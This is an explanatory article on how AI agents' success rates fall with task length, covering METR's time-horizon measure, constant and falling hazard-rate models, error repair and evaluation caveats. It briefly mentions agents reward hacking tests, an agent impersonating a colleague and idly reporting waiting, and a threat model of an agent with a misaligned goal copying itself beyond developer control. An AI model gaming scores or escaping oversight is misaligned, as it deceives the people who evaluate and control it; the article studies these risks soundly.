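# How AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, and how reliable a dangerous agent would need to be

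## What does it mean to say an AI agent can do a two-hour task?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line, that runs in a loop so it can take many steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, a surrounding program (the "scaffold") runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next command. This continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Agents write software, run machine-learning experiments and look for security flaws. They succeed less often as tasks get longer, and researchers now commonly describe an agent's ability by the length of task it can complete.

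*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the usual measure, which rates agents by how long tasks take humans. The paper comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems for risks from autonomous action. Ordinary test scores are hard to interpret, and new models reach the top of each test faster than they did the last. Human time puts very weak and very strong models on the same scale. Task length also seems to reflect how agents fail. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often have the skills for each step but struggle more with stringing many steps together.

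*Task length* is the time a skilled human needs for a task, not the time the agent takes. An agent's *success curve*, p(t), is its probability of success on tasks of length t, averaged over the tasks of that length in some pool. The *50 percent horizon*, or T50, is the length at which p(t) equals 0.5, and the *80 percent horizon*, or T80, is the length at which it equals 0.8. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the horizon for any success rate q as p⁻¹(q), the inverse of the success curve. This requires the curve to keep falling as tasks get longer, so T80 is always shorter than T50.

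When someone says that an agent "can do" a two-hour task, they normally mean that its T50 is two hours, so it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In ordinary English, "can do" implies a higher success rate.

### How METR measures a horizon

The suite METR used in March 2025 had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66, which are single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds, because the weakest early models failed everything longer.

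One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run). The choices are "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". At the other end of the range, an eight-hour task gives the agent a Python program that tests trading strategies against past data. The goal is to make the program run thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip, while keeping every function of the original. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks that could be paid projects on their own take around one hour.

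METR measured how long tasks take by timing people as they did them. For the HCAST tasks, it contracted professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. Across the whole suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For 21 tasks they had no usable human time, so they estimated one.

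The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An ordinary average would give two and a half. The geometric mean suits these data because people's times differ by multiples more than by fixed numbers of minutes, and it predicted the agents' results better. In a note on the limits of the measure (METR 2026), Thomas Kwa estimated that ordinary averages would raise the times by about 25 percent.

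Leaving out the failed human attempts is more questionable. It means that a "two-hour task" is one that took two hours for the people who finished it. Kwa and colleagues had a decent reason for this choice, since many people failed because of boredom, interruption or lack of the right expertise, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early on a doubtful task. But discarding failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the failures taken into account and found that they rose by 28 to 47 percent. The human contractors, measured in the same way as the agents, had a T50 of only about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that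 figure artificially low, again because of the incentives.

In the 2025 study, each agent then made about eight separate runs at each task. METR now launches six, according to its page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores each run, and the result counts only as a pass or a fail. Where the score is a matter of degree, METR sets the pass mark at human level. For RE-Bench, that mark is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for "reward hacks", runs in which the agent earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

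In the last step, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's passes and fails. This S-shaped curve relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, and T50 and T80 are the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so that a batch of similar crossword puzzles does not dominate the result. On the 2025 suite, GPT-2, from 2019, had a T50 of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3 had a T50 of about 110 minutes, close to the two hours in this section's heading.

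METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Many of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29 percent of the task lengths in the whole suite are expert estimates.

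The change of suite also showed how much a horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. GPT-5 had a T50 of 138 minutes on the old suite and 214 minutes on the new one, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. Neither model had changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and to a lesser extent to a change in the software that runs the tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5 on the new suite runs from 117 to 480 minutes, so it could defensibly have been called either a two-hour or an eight-hour agent.

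Measurements are less certain for the longest tasks. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026), and METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific numbers for the newest models literally, because the very long tasks are few and their lengths are more often guesses. METR's most recent figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones.

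### Common misreadings

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do by how long they take people. The most common mistake is to read a two-hour horizon as two hours of unattended running. METR explains that agents that succeed at a task are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write in one go what a person would write in several drafts. An agent could also run all night and achieve nothing, which would not lengthen its horizon.

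By a long task, METR means a piece of work that people can't easily split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could take one each. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

"Even odds" is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent passes every two-hour task half of the time, or that it always passes half of the tasks and always fails the others. Actual results fall between the two. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around its horizon on the older suite. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. On the remaining third, the result varied from run to run.

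The people METR timed were new to each task, like a freelancer or an employee on the first day. Someone who knows the project can be far quicker. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a handful of real repairs to METR's own code, and outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', though with so few repairs this is only suggestive. An agent that can do a two-hour task may therefore replace much less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

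The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different. In a note for METR, Kwa reports similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires an agent to look at a screen and operate it. Even within software, a task's length is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

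Ordinary work is messier, too. METR's tasks have complete instructions and answers that a program can check, and the environment changes only when the agent acts on it. No other agent competes or interferes, and few tasks punish a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Among tasks of equal length, each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. Agents improved at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, so messiness gives more reason to doubt how long an agent's horizon is than how fast it is growing.

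An employer cannot necessarily hand an agent with a two-hour horizon every job shorter than two hours. Some work, as METR points out, is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, particularly where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, so T50 is the wrong measure for it.

### When does a long task become a danger?

Employers want an agent to succeed, but the same measurements matter in a different way when the agent has a *misaligned goal*, which is an aim it pursues that its developers and users did not intend. For example, an agent would have a misaligned goal if it set out to copy itself beyond its developers' control without being told to. An agent that helped a criminal on request might do as much harm, but its goal would not be misaligned in this sense because the user intended it.

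A plan to cause serious harm may be a very long task. Kwa and colleagues open their paper with the possibility that AI systems could develop weapons of mass destruction or replicate outside human control, and they call such actions "highly complex". For their forecasts, they chose a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) as a point at which catastrophic actions might become possible. They added that they could not rule out catastrophic harm from a system that managed such tasks "even at 50% reliability". No one has timed a skilled human on a plan of this kind, so its length is a guess. It would also be much messier than METR's tasks, because other people would be trying to stop it and the agent could not undo some mistakes.

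The 50 percent in that remark is a measurement convention, not a threshold chosen because agents become dangerous there. Agents might become dangerous only once they can do such tasks reliably, or as soon as they can sometimes do them. A long plan that people would try to stop at the first visible mistake seems to require an agent that hardly ever makes one. But when a single success is enough to cause the harm, an agent that fails 99 times in 100 may still cause it if it can try often enough.

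## What follows if an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task?

If an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and passes each with the same probability q whatever happened before, its chance of completing the task is q^n. An agent that passes 99 percent of steps finishes a ten-step task 90 percent of the time but a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. Its chance of success falls below 50 percent at 69 steps, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

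An improvement that would barely show on an ordinary test can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. If an agent's success rate rises from 99 to 99.9 percent per step, it has an even chance of completing a task of 693 steps, ten times longer than before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this point under two stated assumptions, that the success rate per step never changes and that the agent never corrects an error.

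In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) of the University of Oxford asked whether METR's data follow this pattern when task length is measured in minutes of human work instead of steps.

### From steps to a half-life

To get from steps to minutes, cut a task of length t into n equal slices and let the agent fail in each slice with probability λt/n. Here λ (lambda) is the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. The agent gets through every slice with probability (1 − λt/n)^n. As the slices become thinner, this approaches

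S(t) = exp(−λt),

where S(t) is the agent's success curve (S stands for "survival", because the formula comes from the statistics of how long things last). At t = T50 the curve equals one half, so λ = ln 2 / T50, and the same curve can take a more readable form:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

Radioactive decay follows this formula, with T50 as the half-life. Each additional T50 of task length halves the chance of success. If an agent with a two-hour T50 has worked for three hours without failing, it is just as likely to get through the next two hours as it was to get through the first two.

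Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, since S(2t) = S(t) × S(t). Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday. The odds depend only on the total length of the work, so they are the same for one 60-minute task, six ten-minute tasks in a row, and a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks.

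The horizon at any other success rate p follows directly. Set exp(−λT_p) equal to p, take logarithms to get λT_p = ln(1/p), and substitute for λ:

T_p = T50 × ln(1/p) / ln 2.

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of T50 | Horizon if T50 is two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 hours |
| 80% | 0.322 (about 1/3) | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 (about 1/7) | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 (about 1/69) | 1 minute 44 seconds |
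| 99.9% | 0.00144 (about 1/693) | 10 seconds |

Each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by ten. An employer who needs 99 percent reliability from this two-hour agent can trust it only with jobs that take a person less than two minutes.

On tasks longer than T50, the odds of success fall just as steeply. The same agent would complete a four-hour task 25 percent of the time, an eight-hour task 6 percent of the time and a 24-hour task about once in 4,000 tries. On a task of one working month (167 hours), the length METR chose as a possible threshold for catastrophic actions, its chance would be about one in 10^25, or effectively zero. But an agent with a T50 of 24 hours would complete the month-long task about once in 124 tries. If the model is right, an agent can go from effectively no chance of completing a long task to a real chance within a few doublings of its T50.

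Ord also used the table to calculate how far T80, T90, T99 and T99.9 would lag behind T50, which was then doubling every seven months. At that pace, T80 reaches any given task length about a year after T50 does, T90 about two years after, T99 about four and T99.9 about six. Faster doubling shortens these lags in proportion.

Under this model, halving an agent's hazard rate doubles all its horizons. Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times for T50 (207 days) and T80 (204 days), as would happen if the hazard rate were constant within each task and halved at regular intervals. If the hazard rate instead declines over the course of a task, halving it throughout more than doubles the horizons. The version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) on the website of the research organization Forethought therefore goes too far in extending the doubling rule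 to success curves of any shape.

### How well does the model fit METR's data?

Ord's test was informal. He took METR's charts for six agents, which show the success rate in each band of task lengths and METR's logistic curve, and drew an exponential curve over each one. Both kinds of curve look like a stretched S on a logarithmic scale of task length. The exponential fitted better for some agents and worse for others, and Ord judged the two about equal overall. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest curve in the field and has one adjustable number, while METR's has two. Simplicity is a reasonable argument for starting with the exponential, but comparing six charts by eye can't show which of two such similar curves fits better, and Ord asked for a formal statistical test.

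Ord also made one numerical check of the model, which predicts that T80 is 0.32 times T50. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data he used, METR had estimated a T50 of 59 minutes and a T80 of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. METR has since found that its fits from that period included an unintended penalty term, as *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 figures for the same agent, which were about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. Because the earlier ratio is below the prediction and the later one is above it, the check is weak evidence for or against the model.

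METR's human contractors did not fit a constant hazard rate. Their T50 was about an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give success rates of 25 percent at three hours, about 6 percent at six hours and less than 1 percent at 12 hours. Their actual success rate was still above 20 percent at 12 hours. Ord suggested that people may be better at fixing a subtask that went wrong earlier, and Hamilton (2026) reads the human curve the same way. Ord also noted that the human curve pools people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard rate, the most able would account for most of the successes on long tasks, and the pooled curve would fall more slowly than a single exponential. Pooling easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on an agent's curve.

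Ord described the constant hazard rate as roughly true of one suite of tasks, and he did not know whether it would hold on others. In a later online discussion he called the model a first-order approximation and a null hypothesis that he expected a better model to beat. By February 2026 he had concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the rate probably falls during a task. Measuring tasks in minutes of human work is also a problem, because the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes means that a minute can't carry the same risk everywhere.

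### Why would longer tasks fail more often?

Ord proposes that the cause is the chain of subtasks described at the start of this section. A longer task contains more subtasks, and an agent that fails any one of them fails the whole task. If the subtasks are about equally risky and their outcomes are independent, the success rate falls exponentially with task length.

The data are also consistent with other explanations. Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, points out that a longer task is also more likely to contain one especially hard subtask. He takes the extreme case, in which only the hardest subtask matters. In this model, random numbers are drawn for both the task and the agent. How many are drawn is proportional to the task's length and to the agent's ability, respectively, and the agent succeeds if it has the highest number. Its chance of success is then 1 / (1 + t/T50).

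At t = T50, both models give a success rate of one half. At twice T50, Hilton's gives one third and Ord's one quarter, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. At eight times T50, Hilton's gives one in nine and Ord's one in 256, so the choice between them matters a great deal for estimating rare successes on very long tasks. Hilton's model also predicts that METR's logistic curves should have a slope of about 1 on his scale, and the slopes for the AI models he checked ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. He thinks the truth probably combines both mechanisms, and Ord agreed that subtasks of varying difficulty must be part of the explanation.

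In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) tested another part of the chain explanation, the idea that a step is equally hard wherever it occurs. Zhao gave a small open model chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next step. Some tasks ended at step 24, while others had the same first 24 steps but continued to step 48. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued. A second model, tested on tasks of 48 and 96 steps, showed a larger drop. For both models, much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the first model the second half as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. For that model, a 48-step task was therefore harder than two 24-step tasks in a row, contrary to the rule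 that only total length counts. The tasks were pure calculation without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents.

### What happens when the agent can repair its errors?

In the chain, a single error is final, but errors in real work can usually be fixed. A programmer who breaks something runs the tests, sees the failure and fixes it. METR's horizons already include this kind of recovery, because METR scores only the result at the end of a run. The hazard rate in Ord's model is therefore the rate of errors that the agent makes and fails to repair.

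If an agent makes errors at a rate e and repairs a fraction r of them before they do harm, its effective hazard rate is

λ = e × (1 − r).

Take the agent that errs on 1 percent of steps, and give it a task of 100 steps:

| Share of errors repaired | Effective hazard per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Even odds at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
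| Nine in ten | 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |

Repairing nine errors in ten is worth as much as making a tenth as many.

This calculation weakens one of Ord's inferences. He took the good fit of the exponential as indirect evidence that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But an agent that repairs a fixed share of its errors still has a constant hazard rate. Its success rate still falls exponentially, only more slowly, so nobody can tell from the curve's shape alone whether the agent makes few errors or repairs most of them. Repair makes the curve depart from an exponential only if the repaired share changes during the task, for example because an agent that understands a project better by the third hour also spots more of its own mistakes.

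Repair also takes time, and an error can do damage before the agent finds it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, with invented but plausible numbers, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run that contains an error has a 5 percent chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps, and more than half of those contain an error. If the agent also has a 25 percent chance per step of repairing an error, it fixes five errors in six, because repair is five times as likely as final failure. The long-run hazard rate then drops from 3 percent per step to just under 0.5 percent, and about 60 percent of runs survive 100 steps, although the agent makes its first mistake as early as before.

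A later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that had failed, when Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by the two. Wang and colleagues found less encouraging results in 95 failed runs from six systems in which several AI agents work together. The error that caused the failure typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72 percent of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the end, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. No response removed the error in any of the 95 runs. An AI model labeled the runs, and a sample of failures leaves out runs that an agent rescued, so these figures don't give a repair rate, but they do show that agents often fail to correct an error even when they have the information to notice it.

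For example, Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Nothing it did in those turns was difficult, and checking once whom it had written to would probably have saved the task.

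Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, looking up each number in a list they had been given, and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's history contained, the more it made at turn 100. Making the model larger did not help, but models that reason at length before answering, as most leading ones now do, did not show the effect. Attempts to correct errors can also introduce them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that prompting a model to reconsider can make it replace a right answer with a wrong one.

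Developers can also build repair into the software around the model. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier state after an error, and it raised success rates on long tasks with several different models. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh call of the model and sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, the winner is wrong with probability

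1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

For a model that errs 1 percent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million, which still leaves only about a one-in-three chance of completing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four cuts the error rate to about one in 100 million and raises that chance to 99 percent. The actual system completed the puzzle without an error.

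A small change in error correction can therefore make an agent nearly certain to finish a task it would otherwise have almost no chance of finishing. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well. Someone has already divided the work into tiny steps, the model's most likely answer to each step is the right one, and mistakes are mostly independent. Voting can't correct a misunderstanding of the task itself, because every vote would share it. Most of METR's longer tasks also require the agent to work out the steps.

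### What if only some steps are essential?

An agent can succeed without repairing every error, because many steps don't matter much. A clumsy variable name, for example, doesn't stop a program from running. If only ten of the 100 steps are essential and the agent has a 1 percent chance of erring on each, it completes the task 90 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent if all 100 were essential.

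The shape of the success curve depends on how the number of essential steps grows with task length. If a tenth of the steps are always essential, the curve is still exponential, with a tenth of the hazard rate it would have if every step were essential. If the number of essential steps grows more slowly than the task, success falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose an agent errs on 5 percent of essential steps, and a 100-step task contains ten of them. The agent then succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the share of essential steps stays fixed, a 400-step task contains 40 of them, and the agent succeeds 13 percent of the time. If their number grows with the square root of task length, the 400-step task contains only 20, and the agent succeeds 36 percent of the time.

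Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) make this argument about text written by language models in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They are responding to critics who argue that long outputs must go wrong because every token (a word or part of a word) has a small chance of being wrong. They reply that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context and that the rest get easier to predict as the text grows. If the number of key decisions eventually stops rising, reliability stops falling. They present this as a synthesis of other people's findings. No one has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single test, or counted the essential steps in METR's tasks.

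METR's horizon measures a task only by how long it takes a person, counting every minute, essential or not. The same agent could therefore have very different odds of completing two plans that would each take a skilled person a month, if one plan lets it notice and undo most mistakes and the other fails at the first mistake.

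## Does the chance of failure really stay constant?

Ord offered the constant hazard rate as a default for others to overturn, and Gus Hamilton made a good case against it in a January 2026 blog post, *Peto's Paradox and the Future of AI Agents*. He refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard rate rise or fall with task length, and the rate fell for every model he tested. If this is right, the exponential curve underestimates success on tasks longer than T50 and overestimates it on shorter ones. The cause of the fall is harder to establish, because the same curve can come from an agent that becomes less likely to fail as it works or from a pool of tasks of unequal difficulty.

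Hamilton's title refers to a puzzle about cancer. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet whales don't die of cancer before they grow up, as they would if each cell carried the same risk as a human cell. This is probably because large animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors. Hamilton asked whether AI agents have similar protection on long tasks.

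### The Weibull model

Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, the next simplest model of survival after the exponential. Its success curve is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the scale and κ (kappa) sets the shape. The hazard rate at length t is

h(t) = (κ/s) × (t/s)^(κ − 1).

If κ equals 1, the hazard rate doesn't depend on t, and the curve is Ord's exponential. If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises with t, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls with t, as a baby's risk of dying does after birth. Each doubling of t multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(κ − 1).

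| κ | Hazard rate when length doubles | Chance of getting through a second T50 after the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Rises 41% | 28% |
| 1 | Stays the same | 50% |
| 0.9 | Falls 7% | 55% |
| 0.6 | Falls 24% | 70% |
| 0.37 | Falls 35% | 82% |

The last column assumes that the curve describes what happens within a single task. If it does, and an agent has a T50 of two hours and a κ of 0.6, then once it has got through the first two hours of a task, it has a 70 percent chance of getting through the next two.

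Hamilton fitted this curve and METR's logistic curve to each AI model's results. He estimated the uncertainty in each κ by refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data. He also checked the results with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which fits all the AI models' results together so that thin data on any one of them matter less.

κ came out below 1 for every AI model and for METR's human contractors. Hamilton put the leading AI models between 0.6 and 0.9 and the humans at about 0.37. More capable models had a far lower hazard rate overall, but their κ was no lower than that of weaker ones. Progress had stretched the success curve without clearly changing its shape. In early February Hamilton reran the analysis on METR's new data, and the overall hazard of GPT-5 and Claude Opus was now similar to that of humans. The humans still had the lower κ, which Hamilton took as a sign that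 they correct errors better. In his reading, a person who understands a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an AI model keeps failing at random throughout.

He was careful about how much to conclude from these numbers. Each fit estimates two related parameters from limited data, and the early models failed so soon that their curves are doubtful. The Weibull curve also didn't fit better overall than METR's logistic curve. Each fitted better for seven of the 14 AI models, and the hierarchical model slightly favored the logistic.

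That tie is weak evidence for a constant hazard rate, because METR's logistic curve also implies a falling one. If the curve's slope is 1 on the scale that Hilton used, the hazard rate at length t is 1/(T50 + t), so it has halved by T50. With a slope below 1 the rate also falls throughout, and with a slope above 1 it rises at first and then falls. The Weibull and logistic curves nearly coincide in the middle of the data but diverge at the extremes, which matters most for anyone who needs 99 percent reliability.

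Neither curve fits the data at every task length. A Weibull hazard rate can only rise or only fall, but Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes implies that the hazard rate falls close to zero there and then rises again. METR could in principle fit a more flexible curve, but says it has too few tasks for more than a couple of extra parameters. κ is therefore best read as a summary of the overall trend.

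Ord accepted Hamilton's finding on 4 February 2026 because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He didn't count the better fit as decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. He said the values clustered around 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range, perhaps because he was describing all the models and not only the leading ones.

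Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent T50 but only an average T80. A low κ would produce this pattern, because a flatter curve puts T80 further below T50, so Ord was quite sure that the model's κ would be close to the human value. He was puzzled when the estimate gave it a κ like that of other AI agents and an overall hazard like that of humans. He suspected noise, and a κ estimated for any other single model could be noisy too.

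### A falling hazard, or different tasks?

This evidence comes from comparing different tasks, not from tracking how an agent's chance of failure changes during a run. Each of METR's tasks has one length, and METR scores a run only at the end, so the "hazard rate at three hours" comes from comparing the success rate on three-hour tasks with the rate on slightly longer ones. Hamilton noted that human time and difficulty are almost the same thing in these data, so he wrote of "task time/difficulty". He still read a κ below 1 as good news about agents, which he took to be getting better over time.

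Suppose instead that an agent never gets better as it works, and its hazard rate is constant within every task. Its half-life is 30 minutes on the hard half of its tasks and eight hours on the easy half.

| Task length | Success on hard kind | Success on easy kind | Pooled success | Single constant hazard, matched at one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% | 58% |
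| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 0.002% | 50% | 25% | 1% |

At four hours, the pooled success rate is three times what a single constant hazard rate would predict. The agent fails nearly all the hard four-hour tasks, so almost all of its successes come from the easy ones, where its hazard rate is low from the start. Someone who saw only the pooled column would conclude that the hazard rate fell as tasks went on. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and four-hour points has a κ of 0.47, although κ is exactly 1 within every task.

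Ord had already raised this possibility in May 2025, when he proposed the constant rate, but did not return to it in his revision. The explanation requires only that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and they clearly do. Nguyen and Fithian looked at the sets of runs in which one AI model tried the same task several times. If success depended only on task length, about 60 percent of those sets should have been all passes or all failures, but 83 percent were.

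The rival explanation is that agents get better at recovering from errors as they work. The repair formula from the previous section gives the size of the improvement this would require. Suppose an agent makes errors at a steady rate and its hazard rate falls only because it repairs a growing share of them. With a κ of 0.6, the hazard rate is two-thirds lower at four hours than at 15 minutes, so an agent that repaired half of its errors at 15 minutes would have to repair about five in six at four hours. Such a large improvement is possible for an agent that has spent the time learning how a project works, but METR's pass-or-fail scores cannot confirm it.

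Zhao showed that any pooled Weibull curve with κ at or below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. If the tasks all share one κ and differ only in difficulty, pooling makes the curve flatter than it is within each task, so the fitted κ is only a lower limit on the true κ. A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and very unequal difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53.

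The same problem affects Hamilton's comparison with humans. The human curve also pools people of different ability, as Ord noted, and this would lower the human κ even if people were no better at correcting errors.

Inaccurate task lengths can also flatten the curve. If some tasks rated at two hours take one hour and others take four, the measured success rate at two hours mixes in the rates for shorter and longer tasks. METR expects such noise to lower its estimates of T80 in general and to raise its estimates of T50 for the most capable models. Both errors widen the gap between T80 and T50 and so lower the fitted κ.

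Whatever the cause of its shape, the pooled curve still gives the right odds for a new task of known length drawn from the same pool, but it is a poor guide to a particular run. If the failure rate falls because the pool mixes easy and hard tasks, an agent three hours into a task is no less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start, although getting that far suggests that the task is one of the easier ones. The agent will also probably fail again at a task it has already failed, which matters for the later question of repeated attempts.

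### Evidence from repeated runs

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as to pass one two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so the agent is more likely to pass the two-hour task. If the rate rises, the agent is less likely to pass it.

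The table below shows how large the difference can be. It compares the imaginary agent's mixture with a pool of tasks that are all equally hard and on which the hazard really does fall. Both have pooled success rates of 58 percent at one hour and 36 percent at four hours.

| | Passes the same one-hour task twice | Passes a two-hour task once |
|---|---|---|
| Hard and easy tasks, constant hazard in each | 45% | 45% |
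| Equally hard tasks, falling hazard in each | 34% | 47% |

Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs. Across more than 600 combinations of model and method, no 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. Many of the combinations use the same runs, so they are not all independent evidence, and failing to detect a fall doesn't prove there is none. But if agents became much less likely to fail as they worked, we would expect to see some sign of it.

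For the most capable models, which Zhao defined as those with a T50 of at least 100 minutes, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. In METR's older data, the entire interval was in the rising range for all five such models. In the newer data, this was true for nine out of ten under the main method, but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. Across all 20 models in the newer data, the median κ inside tasks was about 1.5 under the main method and about 1.3 on the timed tasks. It was about 1.0 on tasks whose length experts had guessed, though only 13 models had enough data for this estimate. Zhao could not explain why the source of the times makes such a difference.

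Another paper, *The Declining Hazard Reported for AI Agents Is a Pooling Artefact* (submitted anonymously in 2026), independently reached a closely related result. According to Zhao, it also used METR's repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks, and its corrected values of κ were above 1.

These corrections assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. But longer tasks may be harder from the first minute, perhaps because they come with more files to read or longer instructions. The success rate would then drop faster with length than the extra time alone explains, and the estimate would show a rising hazard even if the hazard were constant within each task. This effect biases κ up, whereas pooling tasks of unequal difficulty biases it down.

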